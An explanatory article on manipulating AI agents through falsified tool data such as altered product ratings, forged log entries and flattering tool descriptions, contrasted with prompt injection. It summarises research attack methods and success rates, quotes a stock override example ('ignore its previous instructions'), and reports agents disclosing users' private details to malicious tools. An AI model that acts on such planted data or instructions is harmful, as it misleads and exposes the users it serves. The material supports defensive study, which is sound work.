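# Steering AI Agents with False Numbers and Structured Data

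## How an agent turns tool results into a decision

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. A language model by itself only continues text, but one connected to a shop's catalogue, a price feed or a database can look up items, compare them and place an order. Its information about the catalogue comes from the values its tools return, such as a price, a rating, a date or a column label. Someone who can change one of those values can change what the agent does without giving it any instructions. False data is a well-formed value that has been altered or invented in this way. It is less familiar than prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in material that an agent reads, and people easily confuse the two because both can arrive in a tool result.

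People use the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, while in an agent, the language model picks each step and the tool for it as it goes. At a developer conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic described agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop", as recorded by Simon Willison (2025).

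### The loop

An agent might be asked to buy the cheapest headphones with a rating of at least 4.5. It has one tool that searches a shop and another that places an order.

1. The application, meaning the ordinary program around the model, sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, which names the search tool and gives the words to search for.
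3. The application runs the search and adds the tool result, a list of headphones with prices and ratings, to the conversation.
4. The model processes the whole conversation again, reasons about the listings and writes a second tool call, to order one of them.
5. The application places the order and adds the confirmation. The model has no more calls to make, so it writes its answer to the user.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe nearly the same cycle for developers who build on their models. The model usually runs nothing itself. It receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code that produced the result. So if someone has edited the catalogue that the search tool draws on, the conversation may show no sign of the edit. The model can't fall back on its training either, because training can't supply current prices, which Anthropic lists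 among the reasons to use a tool.

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a language model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought adds to the text the model works from but changes nothing outside it. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, brings back an observation. This was meant to stop the model from making facts up. Yao and colleagues checked 200 answers to multi-step questions by hand, half from ReAct and half from a model that reasoned without looking anything up. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookup and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Although nobody had tampered with Wikipedia, these tests show that an agent using lookup relies less on its own memory and more on whatever the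 tool returns.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, write the loop down formally. The agent's context is all the text it has in front of it: the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the record of earlier steps. At round k the model chooses an action from the context cₖ₋₁. The tool returns an observation yₖ, and the application forms the next context by the rule

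cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ

where τₖ is the record of actions and observations, and ⊕ means appending the new turn. The rule attaches no measure of reliability to yₖ. A rating that enters the context in the first round is still there in the fifth, next to everything else, and every later choice depends on it.

Developers have had good reason to build agents this way. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic called it crucial for an agent to get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, and gave tool results and code execution as examples. The phrase fits the pass or fail result of a program's tests better than it fits a star rating that a seller typed into a form.

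### What a tool result looks like

Much of what tools return is structured data, meaning records with a named field for each value. A record for one pair of headphones might look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

```json
{
  "item_id": "C",
  "title": "Wireless headphones",
  "price": "92.00 USD",
  "availability": "in_stock",
  "star_rating": "4.10",
  "review_count": 254,
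  "lastModified": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z"
}
```

All the fields except the last follow OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the format shops use to submit their catalogues to OpenAI. The last field is a timestamp showing when the information most recently changed. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a tool attach a modification time to its results.

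A schema specifies which fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose schema requires a number for the temperature, text for the conditions and a number for the humidity. The server, which is the program that offers the tool, must return results that conform to any output schema it has declared, and the application on the agent's side should check that they do. This check would catch the word "warm" in the temperature field, but not a reading of 22.5 degrees on a day when the true figure was 5. Similarly, a schema for headphones could reject a rating of 46 on a five-point scale, but it would accept either 4.1 or 4.6, whichever was true. A false timestamp can also be in the correct format.

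A structured record normally reaches the model as text. OpenAI advises developers to return a tool's output as a string in any format, which the model then interprets. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that returns structured content should also send the same data as plain text for compatibility with older applications. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the result goes in a message with the role "user", the same role as the person's request, though a label marks the block as a tool result.

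Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sort the contents of this shared context by how far a designer should trust them. They count the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, and put training data and documents fetched from a reference store somewhere in between. Markers separate the pieces, but the model still processes them as a single sequence, with no barrier that stops an untrusted piece from influencing the outcome. Ordinary data is supposed to have that influence, since an agent that ignored the ratings could not do the shopping.

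In a newer arrangement, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model may never see most of the values. It writes a short program that calls the tools, filters and ranks the results, and returns a smaller result to the model. For the headphones, the program could drop every listing rated below 4.5, sort the rest by price and return the first. A false rating would steer that program just as surely, and the model would see less data that might look odd. OpenAI recommends direct calls when each result needs the model's judgement, and for purchases or other actions that need approval.

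### Prompt injection in outline

Prompt injection is text, planted in material that an agent reads, that tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. Researchers have studied the indirect form, where the text comes in through a web page or document, since at least *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). One demonstration in that paper placed an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article and a second one behind a particular search term. Wen and colleagues give the example of a product review that tells a shopping agent to ignore its previous instructions and email the user's card details to the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that such attacks can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.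 A database engine, by contrast, can keep a user's input apart from its commands. The planted text also stays in the agent's context. In Wen and colleagues' tests of an undefended agent on four-round tasks, the attack succeeded 60.53% of the time when the instruction first appeared in round one and 15.38% when it first appeared in round two. They distinguish attacks on control flow (which steps the agent takes) from attacks on data flow (the values those steps work on), but both kinds begin with injected text.

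### The headphones example

False data needs no injected text. Suppose the search returns three listings.

| Listing | Price | True rating | Rating after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $89 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B | $95 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| C | $92 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

With the true ratings, A and C both fall below 4.5, so the agent buys B, the only listing left. If someone changes C's rating from 4.1 to 4.6, B and C both pass, and the agent buys C because it costs three dollars less.

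The error is that the record doesn't match the headphones, and the agent cannot check this from inside the conversation. The agent followed its instructions exactly. It called the right tool, applied the user's threshold, compared the prices correctly and ordered the cheapest listing that qualified. Nothing it read contained a command. It searched and then ordered, as before, and only the item it ordered was different.

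The example also shows that a false value matters only if it changes the decision. Raising C's rating to 4.4 or cutting its price to $50 would have no effect, because its rating would still be too low. But if A's rating were a tenth of a point higher, the agent would buy it.

### Who can change a value, and which ones

The seller of C can influence the agent most directly where sellers supply their own ratings. In OpenAI's product feed, the shop provides the price and stock status, and may add the average star rating and number of reviews. Search Engine Land, a trade publication on search marketing, contrasts this with Google, which keeps reviews outside the product feed. The publication could not say how much weight OpenAI gives the ratings. OpenAI requires the rating and review count to describe the same set of reviews, but a seller who ignored that rule could still submit a correctly formatted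 file. A seller can edit only its own rows, so the seller of C can raise C's rating but cannot lower B's.

Reviewers cannot set a product's average rating directly, but they can raise or lower it by posting reviews, including on a competitor's product. Suppose each listing has 254 reviews, as in OpenAI's sample entry. Lifting C to the 4.5 threshold would take about 200 new five-star reviews, and lifting A would take about 50. Only eight one-star reviews would pull B below the threshold, and then no listing would qualify. For a product with many reviews, blocking a purchase therefore takes far fewer reviews than winning one. If each listing had ten reviews, a handful of posts would be enough for either. Where a feed accepts whole records from the public, a poster can also add an invented one.

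A tool provider, the company or person that runs the search tool, can change anything the tool returns. It can raise C, lower B, backdate a price or leave B out of the results. Checking the output against a schema gives little protection, because under the Model Context Protocol the provider writes both. The protocol's developers do ask applications to validate tool results before passing them to the model, and to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. An intruder who gets into the provider's database can make much the same changes while the intrusion lasts.

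Someone who intercepts the connection between the agent and a tool can change any field in the results sent over it, but not data that travels by another route. Encryption makes this much harder. For purchases made through ChatGPT, OpenAI requires that its traffic to merchants use version 1.2 or later of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting web connections, with a valid public certificate. TLS detects changes made in transit, so an interceptor would have to control one end of the connection or get the agent's side to accept a false certificate. TLS does not help against a seller, reviewer or tool provider, who can put the false 4.6 rating into the record before the connection opens.

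## What separates false data from an injected instruction

The seller who raised C's rating to 4.6 won a sale without giving the agent an instruction. A planted sentence telling the agent to buy C might have led to the same sale, so false data and prompt injection can't be told apart by outcome alone. An altered or invented value counts as false data when it meets three conditions.

1. It directs nothing. The value is a claim about something, such as a product's rating, and the agent works out what to do about it.
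2. It is well formed, with the type, range and position that the agent's software expects of a true value.
3. It changes the decision while the task stays the same. The agent still does the job its user gave it, but with a different result.

A quick test is to ask whether the user would want the resulting action if the value were true. If C had really earned a 4.6, the user would have wanted C. The planted review described earlier contained an instruction to email card details to a stranger, and no fact about headphones would make the user want that. The test can't replace the conditions, because an attacker can word an order as a fact. For example, an attacker might write in a listing that the shop ships only to buyers who send a copy of their passport to a certain address. Some users would want the agent to send one if that were true, but the sentence is still plainly an instruction to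 the agent.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, made a similar distinction. They use "data injection" for material that gives the agent no explicit instruction but leads it to do something harmful as it tries to carry out the user's request. In one example, a user asks for a news summary by email, and a false report ends up in the message. Their category is wider than false data, because it also includes a fake installation guide, full of instructions, that the agent finds and follows at the user's request.

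### Control flow and data flow

Kim and colleagues compared data injection to an older kind of attack on ordinary software. A running program's memory holds control data, such as the address of the next instruction to run, and the other data the program works on, such as user names, file paths and yes-or-no flags. In the early 2000s, most attacks on memory bugs overwrote control data so that the program ran code the attacker chose, and many defences protected only control flow.

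Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, tested whether attackers could do as much damage without altering control data. They attacked real web, file-transfer and remote-login servers by corrupting configuration settings, user identities, user input or values that determine a yes-or-no decision. Each attack was as severe as a control-data attack through the same bug.

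Their attack on WU-FTPD, a popular file-transfer server, shows how this works. During a transfer, the server briefly gave itself administrator rights for one operation, then returned to the rights of the logged-in user, whose ID number it had stored in memory. Chen and colleagues logged in as an ordinary user and exploited a bug to overwrite that number with 0, the administrator's ID. The server followed its usual steps, but the last one now left it with administrator rights. They could then download the password file, add an account with full rights and upload it again, all without the server running any foreign code.

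The yes-or-no decisions are even closer to the headphones example. A login routine may have many steps, but it eventually accepts or refuses the user, often based on a single true-or-false value. Agents rely on such values too. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives the example of a compromised tool server that changes a safety check's result from true to false.

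Chen and colleagues suspected that attackers had favoured control data only because attacking it was easier and took less knowledge of the target program. They expected attackers to switch to non-control data once defenders blocked control-data attacks. Twenty years later, Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, judged that the threat still hadn't received adequate attention, although researchers had shown that attacks on data alone could make a program perform any computation.

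An agent's control flow is the steps it takes, and its data flow is the values those steps use, including any value that decides which step comes next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses this division to describe a defence in which one model fixes the plan before the system reads any untrusted material. A plan for the headphones might be to search, drop everything rated below 4.5 and order the cheapest listing left, or report back if there is none. Raising C's rating changes which item the agent orders. Lowering B's rating below 4.5 makes the agent take the other branch and report back without buying. The plan allows both outcomes. The paper calls the second kind of attack "branch steering", where false observations lead an agent into a valid but harmful branch of an approved plan.

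How serious this looks depends on what the designer wants to protect. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), which covers attacks through an agent's memory, aims for control-flow integrity and explicitly excludes the correctness of the content. By that standard, nothing went wrong when the agent bought C. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring outcomes to stay within what the user authorised even when they depend on untrusted data. This is hard to enforce because the user meant headphones with a true rating of at least 4.5, but the software can check only the recorded rating.

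The comparison with memory attacks fails here. A year after Chen and colleagues' paper, *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* observed that nearly all memory attacks write data to unintended locations. A defender can look for those writes. The seller of C, however, put a rating in the rating field of its own record. No bug was involved, and the false value travelled by the same route as a true one.

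Because the task goes ahead as planned, the usual measures of success can also miss the change. In *DIBench* (2026), which tested agents that operate phone apps, deceptive content sometimes raised the share of tasks the agents completed. The agents spent fewer steps filtering and searching and picked an option sooner, whether or not it was the right one.

### What false data is not

An honest error can have the same effect as false data. A stale cache could put the same 4.6 in C's record, and a comparison with the shop's own reviews would expose the error in either case. The difference is that an attacker chooses which value to change. Chen and colleagues cited experiments in which random memory errors, some of them flipping a single true-or-false value, opened security holes in servers and firewalls. A software bug is worse because it lets the attacker choose the exact location in memory.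 A stale feed might misstate any of a thousand ratings, most of which have no bearing on the purchase, whereas the seller of C changes the one that wins the sale. Many honest failures also come with an error code. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) calls poisoning "silent" only if the altered result keeps the expected format, reports success and can still support a plausible answer.

Someone can also mislead an agent with true figures. If the tool provider leaves B out of the search results, every remaining value is still correct. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) treats false facts and selective evidence as separate forms of what it calls information injection. Checking each rating against an independent source would catch the false 4.6 but not the missing row. To catch the omission, a defender has to know what the list should have contained. If the provider also reported "2 results" for a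 shop with three, it would be adding false data to the omission.

Persuasion in prose tries to change how the agent weighs the facts. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgment manipulation. In their example, the praise a paper heaps on itself leads a reviewing agent to score it too highly. They require that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

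where q is the user's request, d is the data the agent must read, J is its decision and δ is any inserted content that doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Praise leaves the paper's contribution as it was, so the score shouldn't move.

It is less clear how this formula applies to a false rating. If a correct reasoner is one who reasons correctly from the record, the false 4.6 changes the right answer, so the requirement doesn't apply, and an agent could satisfy it perfectly and still buy C. If a correct reasoner is one who is right about the headphones themselves, the requirement does apply, but the agent must then disregard a false figure that looks just like a true one. Qu and colleagues argue that four properties together protect an agent from end to end. Besides sound judgment, they require that every action trace back to a user's instruction, that sensitive data stay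 within bounds and that tools do only what they declare. If sound judgment only means reasoning correctly from the record, an agent with all four properties could still be misled by a seller's false rating.

A change that affects only the format leaves the facts the same. Reordering the columns, or writing "$92" for "92.00 USD", should not change the agent's purchase. If it does, the agent has a robustness problem, but the data is still true. A formatting change can easily make the data false by accident, though. Changing the label "USD" to "EUR" is in one sense a formatting change, but it also gives every item a false price.

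### Injected instructions that change only a value

An injected instruction can produce the same result as false data. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe an invoice for $500 with a planted sentence telling the agent to report $50. Changing the printed total to $50 would produce the same summary. Chang and colleagues call the planted sentence content-only manipulation because it changes what a tool call or answer contains but not the sequence of actions. *ARGUS* (2026) uses the name argument injection for payloads that put an attacker's values into a valid tool call, and Wang and colleagues have a similar category, parameter manipulation. A filter can look for the injected instruction in all of these attacks, but an altered total contains no instruction to find.

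Whether an instruction changes actions or only content is one of nine dimensions in Chang and colleagues' classification. Each dimension has two possible values.

| Dimension | The two values |
|---|---|
| Source | untrusted or trusted by the system |
| Fragmentation | one payload or several |
| Visibility | visible to the user or hidden |
| Interpretability | readable directly or only after decoding |
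| Conditionality | unconditional or dependent on a condition |
| Agent state | left alone or changed for later tasks |
| Topic | unrelated or related to the user's task |
| Intended effect | different actions or only different content |
| Original task | disrupted or preserved |

That makes 512 possible combinations. Chang and colleagues found that 19 of the 144 possible pairs of values never occurred in nine existing benchmarks. They then took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and had a language model rewrite each one so that it was on topic, depended on a condition and changed only content. All 40 original attacks had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with no added defence, but seven of the rewritten ones succeeded. One rewritten attack succeeded against CaMeL, a defence that plans from the user's request alone and applies rules to tool calls, but under CaMeL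 the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. Three succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected text, and under PromptArmor the agent completed 90% of the tasks.

The numbers are small, and the comparison is biased towards the rewritten attacks. The researchers chose the model partly because it had resisted every original, so its failures could only go up. They also changed three properties at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from altering only content. Still, the results are evidence that a model can reject an instruction unrelated to the user's task and follow one that stays close to it. False data goes a step further because it contains no instruction at all. The classification doesn't cover it, since it only classifies injected instructions.

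### A recommendation in a field, and a flattering tool

Suppose a record contains the field "recommended: true". If the shop's schema defines this to mean that its staff have tested the product and liked it, the field is a factual claim, and a seller who sets it without any such test has supplied false data. If the seller adds the field without a definition, there is no way to say what would make it true, so it amounts to praise. A field reading "next_action: purchase" would be an order, even if it is correctly formatted.

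A sentence worded as a command can also be a false description. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) looks at the project notes that coding agents read before they start work. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" records how the code looked when someone wrote it, so it becomes false once the code changes. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents, pass the notes to the model under the heading of instructions, while the code itself arrives only as a tool result. The stale line is an honest error that nobody planted, but a filter that judged by grammar would class it as an instruction and miss that it had become untrue.

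Tool descriptions raise the question of praise on a larger scale, because an agent chooses its tools largely by their names and descriptions. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who publishes a tool on an open marketplace and can write its name, description and list of inputs, but has no access to the agent's model or standing instructions. A language model drafts several versions of the tool's entry, and the attacker tests each one on typical requests to see how often an agent picks it over ordinary tools. The attacker then bases the next round on the best versions, giving extra weight to those that improved most on their predecessors.

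Mo and colleagues tested the results in ten simulated settings, such as investment management and IT operations. They gave each agent a made-up user profile with 11 personal details and a standing instruction not to disclose them. The table shows how often agents called the malicious tool.

| Model | Attacker knows the agent's field and tools | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
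| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

When the attacker knew the field, the agents still completed 86% to almost 100% of their tasks, and they usually passed on the private details too. Descriptions that claimed broad coverage were especially effective. Even without optimisation, asking a language model to write an attractive entry got the tool called 72% to 90% of the time, and repeated rounds of optimisation added 4 to 12 points. When the tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol, the attack still succeeded 81% to 88% of the time against agents whose field the attacker knew.

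Mo and colleagues report mixed results for defences in the prompt, though they conclude that such defences are nearly useless against this attack. A standing rule to reject suspicious tools cut the attack's success rate by about 20 points on Gemma and Llama when the attacker didn't know the field, but made little difference when the attacker did. All four models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a new agent.

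A malicious tool's entry is only partly false data. It is well formed and leaves the user's task unchanged, but its false claim about the tool's coverage alters control flow by changing which tool the agent calls. If that claim were true, the user would want the agent to choose the tool. If the claim is too vague to be true or false, it is persuasion. The list of inputs is different again because it includes personal details, and even a true claim about coverage would not make the user want to hand those over.

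### Error messages and forged logs

Error messages are hard to classify because the useful ones often include a fix. "Server unavailable" is false data if the server is running, and it may send a shopping agent to a competitor. A false diagnosis, such as a claim that a software library is out of date, is also false data. If the message includes an instruction to install a certain version, it still passes the test, because a user whose library really was out of date would want the update. By contrast, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes prompt injections presented as error messages, which require the agent to follow further instructions before the tool will return a result.

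*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, examines an attack on IT agents that combines a false diagnosis with a specific fix. These agents investigate faults in large computer systems and propose or carry out repairs, a practice called AIOps. They work from telemetry, the logs, measurements and request records that a system produces about itself. The researchers played an outsider with no access beyond the system's public website. Such an attacker can't edit the logs but can add entries to them, because many applications record some of the text in a failed request, such as the user name or web address. The researchers sent large numbers of faulty requests, using those fields to give a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair. The failures also set off an alert, which led the agent to investigate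 the logs.

The researchers ran the attack on three applications, with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: adding a malicious source of software, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening the system's settings. They ran each combination five times, for 180 trials in total, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The attack succeeded least often, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application that recorded only web addresses, where the encoding garbled the text. It also succeeded less often with GPT-4.1 (84%) than with the older GPT-4o (96%). Both models are now old, and the trend suggests that current models would resist the attack better, though nobody has repeated the trials on them. In one run, the agent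 added the server's exact software version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, to the false explanation. That detail would probably have made the report more convincing to a human reviewer.

Pasquini and colleagues then kept the harmful repair but replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt-injection openings, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They ran each opening three times in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In just over half the runs the agent identified the entries as malicious, and in most of the others it ignored them. Both versions told the agent what to install, but it complied only when the instruction came with a believable reason instead of a command to disobey. Among detectors built to spot injections, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 missed every case of the believable version, and DataSentinel, a research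 system, missed 85%.

Each forged entry combined a true count of failed requests, from failures the attacker had caused, with a false diagnosis and an instruction for the repair. These results therefore don't measure the effect of false data alone, and the 90% shouldn't be used as the success rate of an altered number. The entries also weren't especially well formed. A field for a user name held a paragraph of technical advice, and GPT-4.1 sometimes rejected the entries for looking wrong. An altered error count would have shown fewer signs of tampering.

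### Where the line matters for defence

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, works because the attacker's text and the useful data sit in separate parts of a log entry. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends faulty requests containing a unique marker and searches the telemetry for it. The marker appears wherever an outsider can insert text, and a language model writes templates that identify those places. During operation, AIOpsShield replaces the text in those places with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused several errors.

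With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The defence made little difference to the agent's performance when there was no attack. On 12 fault-finding tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it. The defence can fail if the setup misses a place where outsiders can insert text, or if a log has too little structure for a template to match. It also does not protect against a malicious tool or an attacker who reaches the agent by another route.

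A shop can't use this method, because a shopping agent that saw "Rating#12" in place of 4.6 couldn't check it against its user's threshold. IT agents lose little when they can't read what a stranger typed as a user name. The distinction between false data and instructions matters in practice because a defender can delete an injected instruction without losing anything the user needs, while deleting a suspect rating may make the task impossible. The defender has to find out whether the rating is true, which takes evidence from outside the record.

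*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model can't recognise hostile text by asking whether the text affected its behaviour, because legitimate evidence affects it too. The user's request also matters. Chang and colleagues note that a line in a document asking the reader to send a report to a certain address is just content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. In the second case, a filter that removed every instruction would stop the agent from doing its job, and one that allowed them all would also let a false address through.

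## How far a changed price, rating or date moves a choice

Nobody can gather outside evidence for every field an agent reads, so it helps to know which fields affect its decisions most. Sensitivity is how much a decision shifts for each unit of change in a field, such as how much an extra tenth of a star raises the chance of a sale. Flip size is the smallest change in a field that makes the agent choose something else.

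Under the headphones rule, the flip size is a tenth of a star for A and four tenths for C. Raising a rating has no effect on the choice until it reaches the user's threshold, so a seller who wants to cheat by as little as possible has to know or guess that threshold.

Users often set no cutoff for price or rating. When a user asks for "some good headphones", the agent has to weigh price against ratings and reviews, and any improvement in these makes it somewhat more likely to choose a listing. A seller can therefore benefit from any false increase in the rating without knowing anything about the user's request.

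### A formula for graded preferences

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured these preferences with ACES, a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, copied from Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent received a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts at random, and added badges such as "Sponsored" to some listings. Because the rating changes were random, the effect of a rating can be separated from the effect of the product's quality.

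They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices from a list. Each product i gets a score Uᵢ, and the probability that the agent picks it is

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. The score is

Uᵢ = β₁ ln(priceᵢ) + β₂ ratingᵢ + β₃ ln(reviewsᵢ) + other terms

The other terms cover the product's position, its badges and its general appeal. The rating enters as the number of stars. Price and number of reviews enter as logarithms, so equal percentage changes have equal effects. Going from 100 reviews to 200 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The β values are weights that the researchers estimated from each model's choices.

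| Weight | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| rating | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

These weights come from the October 2025 version of the paper, which the team revised that December, and all three models are now old. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster by the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), uses the same formula, includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and again reports that models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

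An agent's odds of picking a product are the probability that it picks the product divided by the probability that it doesn't. A false rating that adds δ stars multiplies these odds by exp(β₂δ). For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star multiplies them by exp(0.83), or about 2.3. If a product has a 10% chance of being picked, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2.3 to 9, which is a 20.3% chance. The same increase in rating raises the chance from 10% to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

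For very small changes in rating, the chance that the agent picks a product rises by β₂P(1 − P) per star, where P is the current chance. This rate is highest when P is one half. With GPT-4.1, adding a false tenth of a star raises a product's chance from 50% to about 70%, but adds almost nothing for a product the agent hardly ever picks.

### The headphones without a threshold

Suppose GPT-4.1 chooses among the three headphones with no instruction about ratings, and the listings differ only in price and rating. With the true ratings, the formula gives B an 81% chance of being chosen, A 17% and C 1.4%. The table shows how C's chance changes as its seller raises its rating, next to the outcome under the original rule.

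| C's displayed rating | Rule: cheapest rated 4.5 or more | Graded choice: chance of C |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (true) | B wins | 1.4% |
| 4.4 | B wins | 14% |
| 4.5 | C wins | 27% |
| 4.6 | C wins | 47% |

The false 4.6 makes C the most likely choice, narrowly ahead of B at 44%. It no longer guarantees the sale, as it did under the rule, but a false 4.4, which had no effect under the rule, now multiplies C's chance by ten. For a seller with thousands of customers, these probabilities are market shares. The ACES researchers deliberately kept their changes modest, so applying the formula to a jump of half a star may extrapolate beyond their data.

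Falsifying the price would be far less effective. Cutting C's listed price from $92 to $50 raises its chance of being chosen only to 3.5%. With its true rating, C would have to be listed at about $7 to overtake B. In the formula, a lower price always raises the score, although many people would be suspicious of $90 headphones on sale for $7. Falsifying the number of reviews would be more effective than falsifying the price but less effective than falsifying the rating. Ten times as many reviews would help C about as much as an extra 0.2 stars.

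A seller could also use a higher rating to charge more. Allouah and colleagues calculated that a seller who gained a tenth of a star could raise its price by 67% without becoming less attractive to GPT-4.1, by about a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and by a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the extra tenth were false, the buyer would pay a higher price because of it.

Agents in ACES could not have discovered that a rating was false, because the mock shop had no second record to compare it with. Experiments of this kind measure leverage, meaning how much a decision depends on a value that the agent believes. An agent able to check the value might believe it less often. If GPT-4.1 caught the false 4.6 half the time and used the original rating of 4.1, C's chance of being chosen would be about 24% instead of 47%. If it rejected C whenever it caught the false rating, the chance would be slightly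 lower. These experiments don't measure how often agents accept false tool results.

### Near ties

The formula understates the effect of a tiny difference between otherwise identical listings. In another ACES test, one of eight identical listings was given a rating 0.1 higher than the rest. With GPT-4.1's weights, the formula would give that listing about a 25% chance of being chosen. GPT-4.1 chose it 85% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it every time. When one listing was instead 1% cheaper than the other seven, GPT-4.1 chose it in 91% of trials, while the formula would give it a chance barely above 12.5%.

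This is probably because the formula averages over pages where prices, ratings, reviews and badges all vary at once. On a page of otherwise identical products, the one field that differs, such as a 1% discount (92 cents on a $92 product), works as a tie-breaker, and the agent behaves more as if it were following a rule. The change needed to flip a choice should therefore be smallest where several sellers offer the same item on nearly the same terms.

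Some models missed these differences. GPT-4o picked the better-rated listing only 28% of the time. Allouah and colleagues read the explanations for such failures and found that some models had treated all the products as identical, while others had noticed the best one but preferred the "standard" option. Newer models mostly did better. Failures on the 1% discount fell from 64% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 21% for version 3.7 and 0.5% for version 4, though version 4 did worse than 3.7 on the rating test. This is progress when the data is accurate, but an agent that compares numbers more carefully is also easier to mislead with a small falsehood, unless it also gets better at checking the numbers.

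A user's instructions can turn a graded preference back into a threshold. When told to stay within a budget of $25 for a fitness watch or $10 for toilet paper, every model in ACES complied in every trial, except Claude Sonnet 3.5, which failed in 4% of trials. Because models follow budgets this reliably, the flip size for a watch priced at $25.50 is 50 cents.

Position on the page can also decide a near tie. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of being chosen about fivefold, from 4.5%. Position effects remained when the agent received a ranked list of JSON records instead of a screenshot, and an instruction to ignore position did little to remove them. Whoever runs the search tool can therefore steer the agent without falsifying any values. Position effects also make other effects harder to measure, so *A behavioral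 benchmark for LLM booking agents*, which gives 29 models choices between hotels, presents each choice again with the options swapped to cancel out any preference for a slot.

### Badges, nudges and the human comparison

A structured record can also hold true-or-false fields. In ACES, one of these, the "Overall Pick" badge that the shop awards, had a larger effect than a tenth of a star did for two of the three models. It raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the JSON version, the badge is a true-or-false field named "overall_pick". A seller normally can't set it, but an intruder in the shop's database could, and the change would stand out less than a jump in the rating. The "Sponsored" badge lowered the same 10% chance to about 8% or 9%, so hiding it would help the product slightly.

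In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. Their system, ABxLab, rewrites a web page before the agent receives it, much as someone who intercepted the connection would. The researchers varied prices and ratings and added nudges, short persuasive cues such as an expert's endorsement, a low-stock warning or the number of people who bought the item. In some trials they gave the products matching ratings, or matching ratings and prices, so that only the order and the nudge could influence the choice.

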